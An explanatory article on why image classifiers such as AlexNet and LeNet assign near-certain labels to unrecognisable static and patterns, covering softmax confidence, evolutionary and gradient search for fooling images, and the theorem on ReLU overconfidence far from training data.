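# Why image classifiers give confident labels to unrecognisable static, and what this shows about their use of texture

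## What does it mean for an image classifier to be confident?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) reported that a neural network that classifies photographs into 1,000 categories labelled television static "lion" with over 99% confidence.

"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" introduced the term "fooling images" for pictures, produced by a search or optimisation procedure, that people cannot recognise but a classifier labels with high confidence. Some fooling images are static, meaning that their pixels vary independently and form no visible pattern. Others consist of stripes, grids and repeated motifs. A classifier's confidence score, such as 99%, is the output of a formula that measures something much narrower than the everyday word "confidence" suggests.

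### From pixels to scores

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) describes a classifier as a function that takes 3 × H × W numbers, where H and W are the image's height and width in pixels, and returns one number per class. Any list of the right length is a valid input, so the function returns an output for static just as it does for a photograph of a lion.

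The network first produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A fixed formula then turns the logits into probabilities.

An image classifier computes its logits from the pixels using millions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training. For each labelled photograph, the training procedure computes the probability p that the network currently gives to the correct label, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces −log p, the cross-entropy loss. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* shows that minimising this loss amounts to choosing the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. The loss reaches zero only when p is exactly one, so raising the probability of a correct label above 90% still reduces it. The loss is computed only on the training photographs, so it doesn't specify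 what the network should output for static.

ImageNet is one of two training sets that come up often in this subject. Here the name means the collection used in a yearly recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, with exactly one label per photograph. The organisers gathered candidates from Flickr and image search engines, then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each candidate contained the object. A hand check of 1,500 test images found five errors. The classes include far more breeds of dog than kinds of person. The organisers count 120 breeds, while a textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), counts 118 and only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

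MNIST is older and much smaller. It contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels, with ten classes, one for each digit. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the digits to the high school students and Census Bureau employees who wrote them.

The networks come in two main designs. In a convolutional network, each unit responds to a small area of the previous layer, and the same small filter applies at every position, so a patch of fur produces the same response in the top left corner as in the bottom right. Later layers combine these responses over wider areas. AlexNet (the 2012 network behind the lion result), LeNet (an early network for reading handwritten digits) and the more recent ResNet-50 are all convolutional.

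*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) proposed the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-pixel image becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds a vector for its position, and combines information from all the patches from the first layer on. A convolutional network's design specifies which pixels are neighbours, whereas a vision transformer has to learn nearly all of this in training. It therefore needs more data. When trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation (measures against overfitting), the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. They matched or beat those networks only when trained on 14 million to 300 million images.

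### From scores to confidence

In both designs the last step is usually the same formula, softmax. If the logits for n classes are z₁, z₂ and so on up to zₙ, the probability for class j is

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Exponentials are always positive and the denominator is the sum of the numerators, so the values pⱼ lie between zero and one and add up to one. A classifier's confidence in label j is pⱼ.

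Suppose that one of 1,000 logits leads all the others by the same margin m. If the top logit is z, the numerator is exp(z) and the denominator is exp(z) + 999 exp(z − m). Dividing both by exp(z) gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + 999e⁻ᵐ).

A lead of 10 yields about 95.7%, and 99.99% takes a lead of about 16.1. With ten classes, as in MNIST, 9 takes the place of 999 and the same leads go further:

| Lead of the top logit | Confidence, 1,000 classes | Confidence, 10 classes |
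|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 94.3% |
| 6.9 | 49.8% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 99.96% |
| 11.5 | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 16.1 | 99.99% | over 99.999% |

(The columns compare formulas. Two networks can produce logits on quite different scales, so a lead of 5 in one need not be as easy to reach as a lead of 5 in another.)

Real logits are never this tidy, and the nearest rival matters most. If the correct breed in a photograph of a dog leads 998 classes by 16 but one similar breed by only 1, the confidence is about 73%, and lowering the other 998 logits further would barely change it. This is one reason ordinary photographs often score lower than expected. When Nguyen and colleagues ran AlexNet on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, the median confidence was 60.3%, well below the 99% given to static. The median was 86.7% where the label was right and 33.7% where it was wrong.

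### No entry for "none of these"

A classifier's probabilities must add up to one over its listed classes, so even when an image fits none of them, the full probability is divided among them. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) discusses the underlying premise, that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes, as the closed-world assumption. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a network for cats and dogs, which has to classify a photograph of a cactus as one or the other. If a photograph contains both a cat and a dog, the network gives each 50%, which looks like doubt even though both animals may be clearly visible and both logits may be high. ImageNet has the same gap on a larger scale. For example, it has no correct label for a portrait of a judge, since a judge is not a groom, a baseball player or a scuba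 diver.

*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes ordinary classification as modelling p(y | x, y ∈ F), the probability of label y given the image x and given that the true label is on the familiar list F. Whether the true label is on that list is a separate question that needs its own score. Softmax also discards the overall height of the logits, because adding the same constant to all 1,000 of them cancels between numerator and denominator. A network that gives 20 to lion and 10 to everything else has a confidence of 95.7%, and so does one that gives −5 to lion and −15 to everything else. The overall height apparently has something to do with how much an image resembles the training photographs, since the same paper reports that the largest raw logit had outperformed the largest softmax probability as a familiarity score in earlier tests.

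Confidence also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit doesn't change the ranking of the classes, but it increases a lead of 10 to 20, which raises the confidence from 95.7% to 99.9998%.

Softmax confidence only compares the listed classes with one another, but it can still help identify unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) repeats the standard criticisms that these probabilities are generally too high and that there is no reason to trust them outside the training distribution. It also cites two independent studies in which low softmax confidence flagged unfamiliar inputs reasonably well. Even on a dataset where many training images got low confidence, the score separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 84%, meaning that a random familiar image had higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one 84% of the time, against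 50% for guessing. These results are averages, though, and fooling images are made by searching for high confidence, which can turn up exceptions even if they are very rare.

The missing entry explains why static gets some label, but not why that label gets 99%, because 0.1% for each of the 1,000 classes also adds up to one. Nguyen and colleagues note that they could have found low confidence across all classes for unrecognisable images, but did not. The training set had no examples of that output, since every ImageNet classification photograph has a class. The organisers did keep some pictures that the voters had rejected and used them as negative examples, but in the contest's object detection task.

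### Fooling images and adversarial examples

A better-known failure of image classifiers is the adversarial example, a recognisable image that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a case from before their own work, in which a classifier labelled a photograph of a lion "library" after a change too small for a person to notice.

The adversarial lion is almost identical to a photograph that the network labelled correctly, and anyone looking at it can see what the label should be. It shows that a tiny change to a picture can change its label. Static has no correct label on the network's list and is not close to any photograph. The network can still confidently label it "lion", which shows that it can give that label to a picture with no lion in it.

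Gupta and colleagues consider fooling images in some respects a more severe failure than adversarial examples, since the classifier is highly confident about pictures that are "essentially empty". That seems fair as a judgement about what the failure reveals about the classifier's function. It is less clear that fooling images are more dangerous in practice, because a person who glances at one will notice that something is odd, while an adversarial example looks like an ordinary photograph.

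*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) draws a further contrast: fooling images have no coherent label, so researchers cannot fit them into conventional supervised training. That goes too far. Nguyen and colleagues simply gave such images a label of their own, "fooling image", and trained networks with it as one class more. (How much this helps is another matter.)

Whether an image counts as unrecognisable can depend on whether the viewer has been told the class name. Nguyen and colleagues concede that in some of their static images a person might make out features of the class after hearing its name, though not before.

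### Cue, texture and shape

A cue is any property of an image that raises a classifier's score for a class. In a photograph of a pineapple, the brownish yellow colour is a weak cue, because many other things are that colour. The kitchen counter under the pineapple is also a cue if pineapples in the training photographs tend to lie on kitchen counters.

Texture is fine, repeated surface pattern, such as the lattice on a pineapple's rind. A small square cut from the middle of a photograph of the pineapple keeps the texture and little else, and many people could still name the fruit from it. Global shape is the outline and layout of the whole object, here a barrel with a tuft of stiff leaves on top. A black silhouette preserves only this. Local shape is the form of the parts and edges, such as the point of a leaf or the ridge around one segment of the rind. Cutting the photograph into tiles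 and shuffling them destroys the global shape but preserves much of the local shape inside the tiles.

The border between texture and local shape is not sharp. One segment of the rind has a local shape, and a hundred segments side by side make a texture. Researchers place the border differently, which causes some of the disagreements between their studies.

People usually see an object's outline, surface and other cues together, and seldom need to choose between them. A network need not weight these cues as people do, because training favours any features that separate the 1,000 classes in the training photographs. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that many of their patterned fooling images repeated one motif, and suggested that networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects. Other researchers later tested this preference directly, using images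 that combined the outline of one class with the surface of another.

Confident labels on static raise two separate questions. The first is why networks give such high confidence to images so unlike any photograph. The second is whether this shows that networks rely on cues people would not accept as grounds for the label, even when the networks label ordinary photographs correctly. Answering one does not necessarily answer the other. The high scores could be a side effect of how the network's function extends into regions without training data, even if the network recognises real pineapples by their leaves, rind and outline, much as a person would. Or the static could contain faint, scattered instances of the same cues that produce the right label on a real photograph, in which case the correct labels would be somewhat suspect too.

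## How do researchers find static that a network calls a lion?

Nguyen and colleagues found static that AlexNet labels "lion" through a long search. They started from random images, changed them a little at a time, and kept the changes that raised the network's confidence. They ran this search with two ways of describing an image, one that leads to static and one that leads to regular patterns. They also tried a method that calculates the changes from the network's weights. On ImageNet, the search that yields static had by far the lowest success rate of the three methods.

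### Mutation and selection

An evolutionary algorithm is a search loosely modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidates, scores each with a fitness function, copies some of them with random changes (mutations), and repeats. In this experiment the candidates were images, and an image's fitness for a class was the confidence the network gave that class. The search is a "black-box" method because it used only the network's outputs, not its weights.

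The simplest version would search for one class at a time. Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites instead, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate found so far in each of many categories. Its inventors, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the example of a search for fast robots that keeps the fastest one for every combination of height and weight, so that a tall, heavy robot never has to outrun a short, light one. In the fooling experiment the categories were the network's classes. The archive held one champion image per class, so ten for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet. The loop runs as follows:

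1. Generate random images and put the best one for each class in the archive.
2. Pick an image from the archive at random.
3. Copy it and mutate the copy.
4. Run the copy through the network and read off the confidence for every class.
5. In each class where the copy beats the champion, replace the champion with the copy. Go back to step 2.

A single copy can win several classes because the network scores each image on every class. A mutated copy of the lion champion might score lower than its parent as a lion but higher than any earlier image as a tabby cat. It then becomes the tabby champion and a possible parent of later images. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching. It helps with a common problem in black-box search, the local optimum, where no small change improves an image even though much better images exist elsewhere. In a preliminary test on small neural networks, they traced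 the ancestry of four champions and found that the lines of descent often passed through distant parts of the archive. Nguyen and colleagues report that searching for a single class gave the same results, but less efficiently.

Gupta and colleagues, who repeated the experiments a decade later, report that the original ImageNet search used 400 images in each generation, or round of new images. That makes 2 million images over 5,000 generations and 8 million over 20,000. According to *Fooling Code*, the software released with the original paper, 5,000 generations on ImageNet took about four days on 128 processor cores, while a 200-generation run on MNIST takes about five minutes on an ordinary four-core machine.

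### Why one search yields static and the other yields patterns

An evolutionary algorithm mutates a description of the image, called its genome by analogy with biology. The type of description, called the encoding, largely determines what the resulting images look like.

With the direct encoding, the genome is a list of pixel values. An MNIST image has 784 grey levels, and a 256 × 256 ImageNet image has 196,608 numbers, which give the hue, saturation and brightness of each pixel. Every number starts at a random value between 0 and 255, so the first images are static. A mutation picks numbers independently and shifts each by a random amount. At the start each number has a 10% chance of being picked, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. Because nothing links a pixel to its neighbours, a smooth patch or a straight line would need hundreds of independent changes to line up by chance,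 so the images remain static however long the search runs.

The other encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network of simple functions that takes a pixel's position, x and y, and returns its colour. The computer evaluates the same formula at every pixel. If brightness is sin(20y), for example, the picture consists of horizontal stripes. If x appears only in the term exp(−x²), with x measured from the centre, the left half mirrors the right half, because x and −x give the same value. A single mutation that changes 20 to 40 doubles the number of stripes, whereas with the direct encoding the same change would take many thousands of coordinated mutations.

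The CPPNs began with no intermediate nodes, and the search added nodes over time, so it tried simple pictures before complicated ones. The search also chose the connections, their weights, and the function each node applied (sine, sigmoid, Gaussian or linear). A short formula cannot easily give every pixel an unrelated value, so CPPN images are grids, waves and repeated motifs. A network might give high confidence to both static and regular patterns, but the search can only return the kind of image that its encoding readily produces.

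### The results on digits and photographs

The MNIST search targeted a version of LeNet that misread only 0.94% of ordinary test digits. With the direct encoding, every run took at most 50 generations to find static that LeNet labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. With CPPNs, this took only a few generations. None of the images looked like the digits, although the CPPN images contained more strokes.

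Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the cause was LeNet's small training set. With only 60,000 images, the network might have overfitted, tuning itself to peculiarities of its training digits. They therefore repeated the search on AlexNet, which had a far larger training set, running it five times with each encoding. This time the two encodings gave very different results.

| Network and encoding | Generations | Median confidence | Approximate lead of the top logit |
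|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST), direct | 200 | 99.99% | 11.4 |
| LeNet (MNIST), CPPN | 200 | 99.99% | 11.4 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet), direct | 20,000 | 21.59% | 5.6 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet), CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% | 8.9 |

(The last column applies the softmax formula from the previous section, assuming that all the other classes tie.)

The search for static passed 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, even though it ran for four times as many generations as the CPPN search for patterns. The CPPN search found high-confidence images for most classes, many of them at 99.99% or more.

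The CPPN median is close to the 86.7% confidence that AlexNet gave to photographs it labelled correctly. The comparison slightly favours the fooling images, because each was the best of some 2 million candidates for its class, while the figure for photographs describes a typical one. The 21.59% is low compared with 99%, but it is about 200 times what an even split over the classes would give.

The design of the search may have caused some of the difficulty with static. If the mutation rate kept halving as described, mutation changed about 19,700 of an image's 196,608 numbers at the start, about 19 after 10,000 generations, and less than one on average after 15,000. In the last quarter of the run, most new images would have been exact copies of their parents. The scoring may also have disadvantaged static. AlexNet takes images of 227 × 227 pixels, so Nguyen and colleagues cut five crops from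 each image (the centre and four corners), added their mirror images, and averaged the ten confidences. A grid of repeated buttons looks much the same after a shift of 29 pixels, but shifting static changes the values at every position in the network's input.

### Gradient ascent on the pixels

Someone who has the network's weights can search much faster. Training uses backpropagation to calculate how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. With the weights held fixed, the same procedure can calculate how the confidence pⱼ in a chosen class would change if each pixel changed slightly. These slopes make up the gradient. Gradient ascent adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, recalculates the gradient, and repeats.

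Differentiating the softmax formula with respect to the image x shows what each step does:

∇pⱼ = pⱼ (∇zⱼ − Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ).

Here zⱼ is the logit of the chosen class and ∇ is the gradient, the slope with respect to each pixel. The step moves the image in a direction that raises the chosen logit relative to the average of all the logits, weighted by their current probabilities. When tabby cat is the main competing class, the step mainly widens the gap between the lion and tabby logits. An evolutionary search finds such changes by random mutation, while a single gradient calculation gives a direction for every pixel.

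Techniques of this kind predate fooling images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea to neuroscientists who look for the stimulus that makes a brain cell fire most strongly, and survey methods that do the same for artificial neurons. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman had already used gradient ascent to draw pictures of what a network had learned about a class. The pictures contained dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, but the researchers did not report how confidently the network classified them.

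Nguyen and colleagues began with the average of the ImageNet training images and added faint random noise. They then used the gradient to adjust the pixels, raising AlexNet's confidence in a chosen class until it reached 99.99%. This happened quickly for the 20 classes they show, and the images were mostly unrecognisable. Different starting noise produced different images for the same class, so one class can have many such images.

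Constraints that Nguyen and colleagues added to the procedure made the images easier to recognise but somewhat lowered the network's confidence. In one variant, each step also moved the image 1% of the way towards the average picture, which discourages extreme pixel values. The average confidence fell to about 98.6%. Other variants blurred the image a little after every step, which removes fine detail. With the heaviest smoothing, some pictures were clearer still, but many classes never reached 99% confidence.

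### What the lion result amounts to

The static labelled "lion" shows that such an image exists and that someone can find it without looking inside the network. The paper's abstract mentions a lion, and its introduction mentions a motorcycle. A feature in Nautilus reproduced static that the network had labelled a cheetah with at least 99.6% confidence. All these examples come from the small minority of classes for which the search succeeded.

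AlexNet's confidence in ordinary static, such as the picture on an untuned television, should be far below 99%. Each run began with random static, and a champion loses its place only to an image with a higher score. So if a class's champion finished at 20%, none of the random starting images, and none of the millions that followed, had scored above 20% for that class.

Confident static may still exist for the many classes on which the search failed. Gradient ascent, which also works directly on pixels, reached 99.99% confidence on every class shown, although its images look different from evolved static. Gupta and colleagues later raised the median for directly encoded static on AlexNet to 99.91% by giving the search a larger budget. The original 21.59% thus measures how hard confident static was to find with one particular search.

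### The dogs and cats

The CPPN search did much worse than average on ImageNet classes 157 to 286, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as dogs and cats. They offer two explanations, which could both be true.

One possible explanation for why the network is harder to fool into seeing dogs and cats is that it trains on more photographs of them. ImageNet has about 1,300 photographs per class, so its 120 dog breeds add up to more than 150,000 photographs of dogs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network therefore devotes more units to dogs and cats and overfits them less. If so, larger training sets should make networks harder to fool in general.

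The other explanation relies only on softmax, which keeps confidence in one class low when a similar class scores nearly as high, as "Blenheim spaniel" might for "Japanese spaniel". A pattern that raises the logits of all 120 dog breeds equally can give each breed a probability of at most 1/120, or 0.8%, however much it raises them. The search has to find a feature that separates one breed from the others, and such features may be rare or easily disrupted. If this is right, adding more classes, especially similar ones, should make the network harder to fool.

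The contrast between MNIST and ImageNet fits both explanations, since ImageNet has more photographs and also more classes. A better test would add up the network's confidence over all the dog breeds for each failed image. If the total were close to 100%, the network would be confidently labelling the pattern as some kind of dog, and each breed would score low only because softmax divides the total among them. If the total were low, the training data explanation would be more plausible. Merging the breeds into a single "dog" class and repeating the search could also test this. The softmax explanation seems more likely, because it follows from the formula and assumes nothing about how the network allocates its units.

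### The pictures people bred on PicBreeder

Nguyen and colleagues found the unrecognisable images unintentionally. They had hoped that the evolved pictures would look like the objects in question, and they had good reason to expect this from CPPNs.

The reason was PicBreeder, a website where people bred CPPN images. The site displayed a set of pictures, a visitor picked the ones they liked, and mutated versions of those became the next set. The visitor's taste replaced the fitness function. The formulas were the same type as in the fooling experiment. According to *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), which recreated the site with AI models in place of the human visitors, each formula also received a pixel's distance from the centre, which makes radially symmetric pictures easy to draw.

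PicBreeder's users bred many pictures of recognisable things and named them. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a selection of these through an ImageNet network, its top label was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. So CPPNs can draw pictures that both people and networks recognise, though we can't infer from a selection how common such agreement is.

The automated search used the same kind of formula but produced fooling images, partly because its fitness function didn't measure whether people could recognise the image. Once an image reaches 99.99% confidence, making it look more like a starfish barely raises its score. Recognisable pictures are also rare among CPPN images. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the vast majority as uninterpretable blobs, and attributes the thousands of interesting pictures on PicBreeder to users who followed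 whatever caught their eye, with no fixed goal. If a network gives high confidence to even a small share of the blobs, an automated search will probably find one of those before it finds a recognisable picture.

Aiming a search at a particular picture can also make that picture harder to find. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) cites an experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who set an automated search to reproduce pictures that PicBreeder users had bred, including a skull and a butterfly. The search failed, although it used the same evolutionary algorithm as the website. The early ancestors of a good skull do not have to look like skulls, so a search that scores every step by its resemblance to a skull may discard them. MAP-Elites partly avoids this problem, because an image that is useless as a skull can be kept as the best example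 of another class, but it still discards images that are not the best in any class.

The absence of recognisable lions from the results is therefore weak evidence about the network. A recognisable CPPN lion might also have scored 99% if the search had found one. The high scores for the unrecognisable pictures are much stronger evidence, because the network was tested on those images and labelled them with near certainty. Nguyen and colleagues attribute those scores to the network learning boundaries between classes rather than a description of each class.

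## Why can confidence be high so far from any photograph?

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the high scores to ordinary image classifiers being discriminative models, which estimate only p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x. A generative model estimates the joint probability p(y, x), which equals p(y | x) × p(x). It therefore also contains p(x), which should be low for an image unlike the training photographs.

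A toy classifier with a single input shows how confidence can be high for something unlike any training example. Suppose a program separates cats from dogs by shoulder height. Its training data has equal numbers of each, with heights that follow bell curves averaging 25 cm for cats and 45 cm for dogs, both with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The correct lead of the "dog" logit over the "cat" logit is then 0.8 × (height − 35), with height in cm. An animal of 35 cm gets 50% for each label, and a typical cat gets 99.97% for "cat". A horse of 160 cm gives "dog" a lead of 100, so the program labels it "dog" with practically 100% confidence. The horse's height is much further from a typical dog's than a cat's is, but it is also far from the 35 cm boundary, on the dog side.

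A generative model built from the same two bell curves would give the horse the same p(dog | 160 cm). But its p(x) for the horse would be almost zero, because 160 cm is 23 standard deviations above the average dog's height, so a user could discard the label.

Training photographs cover very little of the space that an image classifier divides into classes. With 256 levels for each of 150,528 pixel values, the number of possible images has about 362,500 digits, while ImageNet supplies about 1.28 million training images. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the region assigned to a class can therefore be much larger than the part its photographs fill, and that an image deep inside that region can get high confidence without resembling any of them. They expected generative models to be harder to fool, but in 2014 such models could not yet handle ImageNet, so they left the test to others.

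Discriminative training does nothing to keep confidence low far from the photographs, but that doesn't explain why confidence rises there. A function that gave 0.1% to every class except near the photographs could fit the training data equally well. Radial basis function (RBF) networks come close to this, because their scores are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on training examples, and so fade to zero far from the data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that an RBF network's softmax output approaches an even split as the input moves away. RBF networks are discriminative too, and the proof assumes the usual cross-entropy loss, so the high confidence must also depend on the kind of function that ordinary networks compute.

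### Many small contributions

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this high confidence to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. The most common unit in modern networks, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph consists of two straight pieces. Designers prefer such units because they make networks easier to train.

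In a purely linear classifier, a logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Raising each pixel value by a small amount ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative, increases the logit by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. The increase grows with n even though each pixel value changes only by ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain adversarial examples, in which ε is too small to notice. Static can use the whole range of brightness, so the same effect can be larger.

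In this example, a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, and each is either 0 or 1, which is 0.5 away from mid-grey. Every weight of the lion logit is either 0.0005 or −0.0005. If every deviation from mid-grey has the same sign as its weight, the deviations add 150,528 × 0.5 × 0.0005 ≈ 37.6 to the logit. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and typically change the logit by about 0.1 in either direction (the standard deviation is √150,528 × 0.00025). With 1,000 classes, 99% confidence takes a lead of about 11.5 over the other logits, which is well below the change from the matched static but far above the typical change from the random static.

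Drawing more random images hardly helps. The best of 8 million would add only about 0.5 to the lion logit. A search that keeps each improvement does far better, because a lead of 11.5 requires only about 65% of the signs to agree with the weights, against 50% in random static. That amounts to some 23,000 favourable changes, which an evolutionary search can collect a few at a time. The resulting image would still look like static if the weights formed no visible pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues found something similar in a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. A person looking at the signs of its weights could not readily see how they related to either digit.

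Real networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a photograph and its adversarial version did not lie in the same linear region, a part of the input space in which the network is exactly linear. The network was also less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) raises a different objection, using a toy problem in which a linear classifier perfectly separates two classes of 100 × 100 images. In this problem, the usual recipe for an adversarial example turns an image of one class into a genuine image of the other. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, and the direction of the weights also matters.

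These results count against the strict version of the argument, in which a single linear function applies to both the photograph and its altered copy. They are weaker evidence against the looser version, in which logits keep growing over long distances. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit step by step along an adversarial direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. The logits changed in a piecewise linear way, the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range, and the predictions became extreme once the image had turned into nonsense.

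### Noise that nobody searched for

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested "rubbish class" examples, inputs that a person would place in none of the classes. They drew 10,000 samples of random noise the size of an MNIST digit and counted an error whenever a network gave any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. Softmax regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers, erred on 59.8%, so the error does not require a deep network. An RBF network erred on none.

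The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its errors "5" and none "8", so a particular class was harder to obtain than just any class. To reach a chosen class, Goodfellow and colleagues added a single gradient step to the noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this produced at least 50% confidence in the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They concluded that the evolutionary searches of Nguyen and colleagues were overkill, "or perhaps only needed on ImageNet".

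The MNIST result overstates how confident networks are about ordinary static. The noise followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but MNIST pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so about two thirds of the noise values were darker than black or brighter than white.

### The ReLU theorem

Hein and colleagues turned the point about distance into a theorem. It covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or similar units and the usual forms of pooling. Let x be an input, and let αx be the same input with every number multiplied by α. For almost every x, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100% as α grows without limit. The proof has four steps:

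1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant).
2. Follow the ray αx outwards from zero. The ray can't leave a convex region and come back, because a convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. There are only finitely many regions, so from some α onwards the ray stays in one of them for good.
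3. In that last region, the logit of class j is α(vⱼ · x) + aⱼ, where vⱼ holds the region's weights for class j and aⱼ is a constant. If class k has the largest vₖ · x, its lead over class j is α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ), which grows in proportion to α.
4. Every rival's share of the softmax output then shrinks towards zero, so the confidence in k approaches 100%.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights v in any region, since their logits would then rise together. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition. The theorem holds for "almost every" x because it excludes exact ties for the largest vₖ · x, which have zero probability for a randomly chosen x. Dividing all logits by a constant before softmax, a common remedy for overconfidence, only means that α must be larger to reach the same confidence.

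However, as Hein and colleagues point out, the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Multiplying a photograph by 100 gives brightness values that no image file can hold. Valid images fill a box in which every value is between 0 and 1. The static in the toy example, with every value at 0 or 1, is already as far from mid-grey as an image can be. The theorem shows that a ReLU network is overconfident somewhere outside the box, but experiments are needed to find out whether this also happens inside it.

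Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying small images of uniform random static by the smallest factor, α, that gave 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They then reduced any value above 1 to 1, the maximum for a valid image. On every dataset, more than 98% of the resulting images still got over 95% confidence, but they no longer looked like ordinary static. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at full brightness, so the picture is mostly white with scattered specks.

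They also measured confidence on noise images with no scaling and no search. Half were training images with shuffled pixels and half were uniform static, and all were slightly blurred and stretched to full contrast. Then they searched from each noise image with 200 gradient steps, allowing no pixel value to change by more than 0.3.

| Training set | Classes | Mean confidence on its own test images | On unsearched noise | On noise after the search |
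|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 10 | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

Before any search, random noise got less confidence than real test images on all four datasets, but much more than the 10% or 1% that an even split between classes would give. The CIFAR-10 network was slightly more confident about noise than about photographs of house numbers (80.0%). The small number of classes may partly explain this, so we can't assume these figures carry over to ImageNet, where AlexNet evidently gave most random static low confidence. After the search, average confidence rounded to 100% on every dataset. The toy calculation showed the same contrast between matched and random static.

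*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared several methods on problems with two classes. The fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities to unfamiliar inputs, and their uncertainty about these inputs stayed low or zero however many training examples they had. A Dirichlet process mixture, which estimates how the data are distributed, and a Gaussian process, which compares new inputs with stored ones, gave probabilities of around 50%. The ReLU networks were well calibrated on familiar data, so testing them only on such data would not have revealed the problem.

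### Networks without ReLU, or with normalisation

Many recent networks replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth version of it. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that the theorem does not automatically extend to these networks. A single GELU unit grows in a straight line on one side and fades to zero on the other, but the output of the GELU network they measured diverged in both directions, probably because a trained network contains units facing each way.

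Normalisation makes a larger difference. Layer normalisation, which vision transformers use, rescales a layer's activations separately for each input, so very large activations come out at the same scale as ordinary ones. Confidence can approach 100% along a ray only if one logit's lead over the others grows without limit, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) showed in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. Layer normalisation prevents that growth by keeping the logits bounded. Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, may not, because it rescales by fixed statistics from the training images, so an input 1,000 times too bright stays far too bright.

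Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, reached a related result for networks that predict numbers rather than classes. They analysed infinitely wide networks trained until they stopped improving. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. One layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the average prediction bounded for every training set. Small networks with two layers of 128 units each behaved the same way when trained on simple curves. The guarantee depends on how the network was trained, since they also proved that it fails if the weights can be any that fit the training data.

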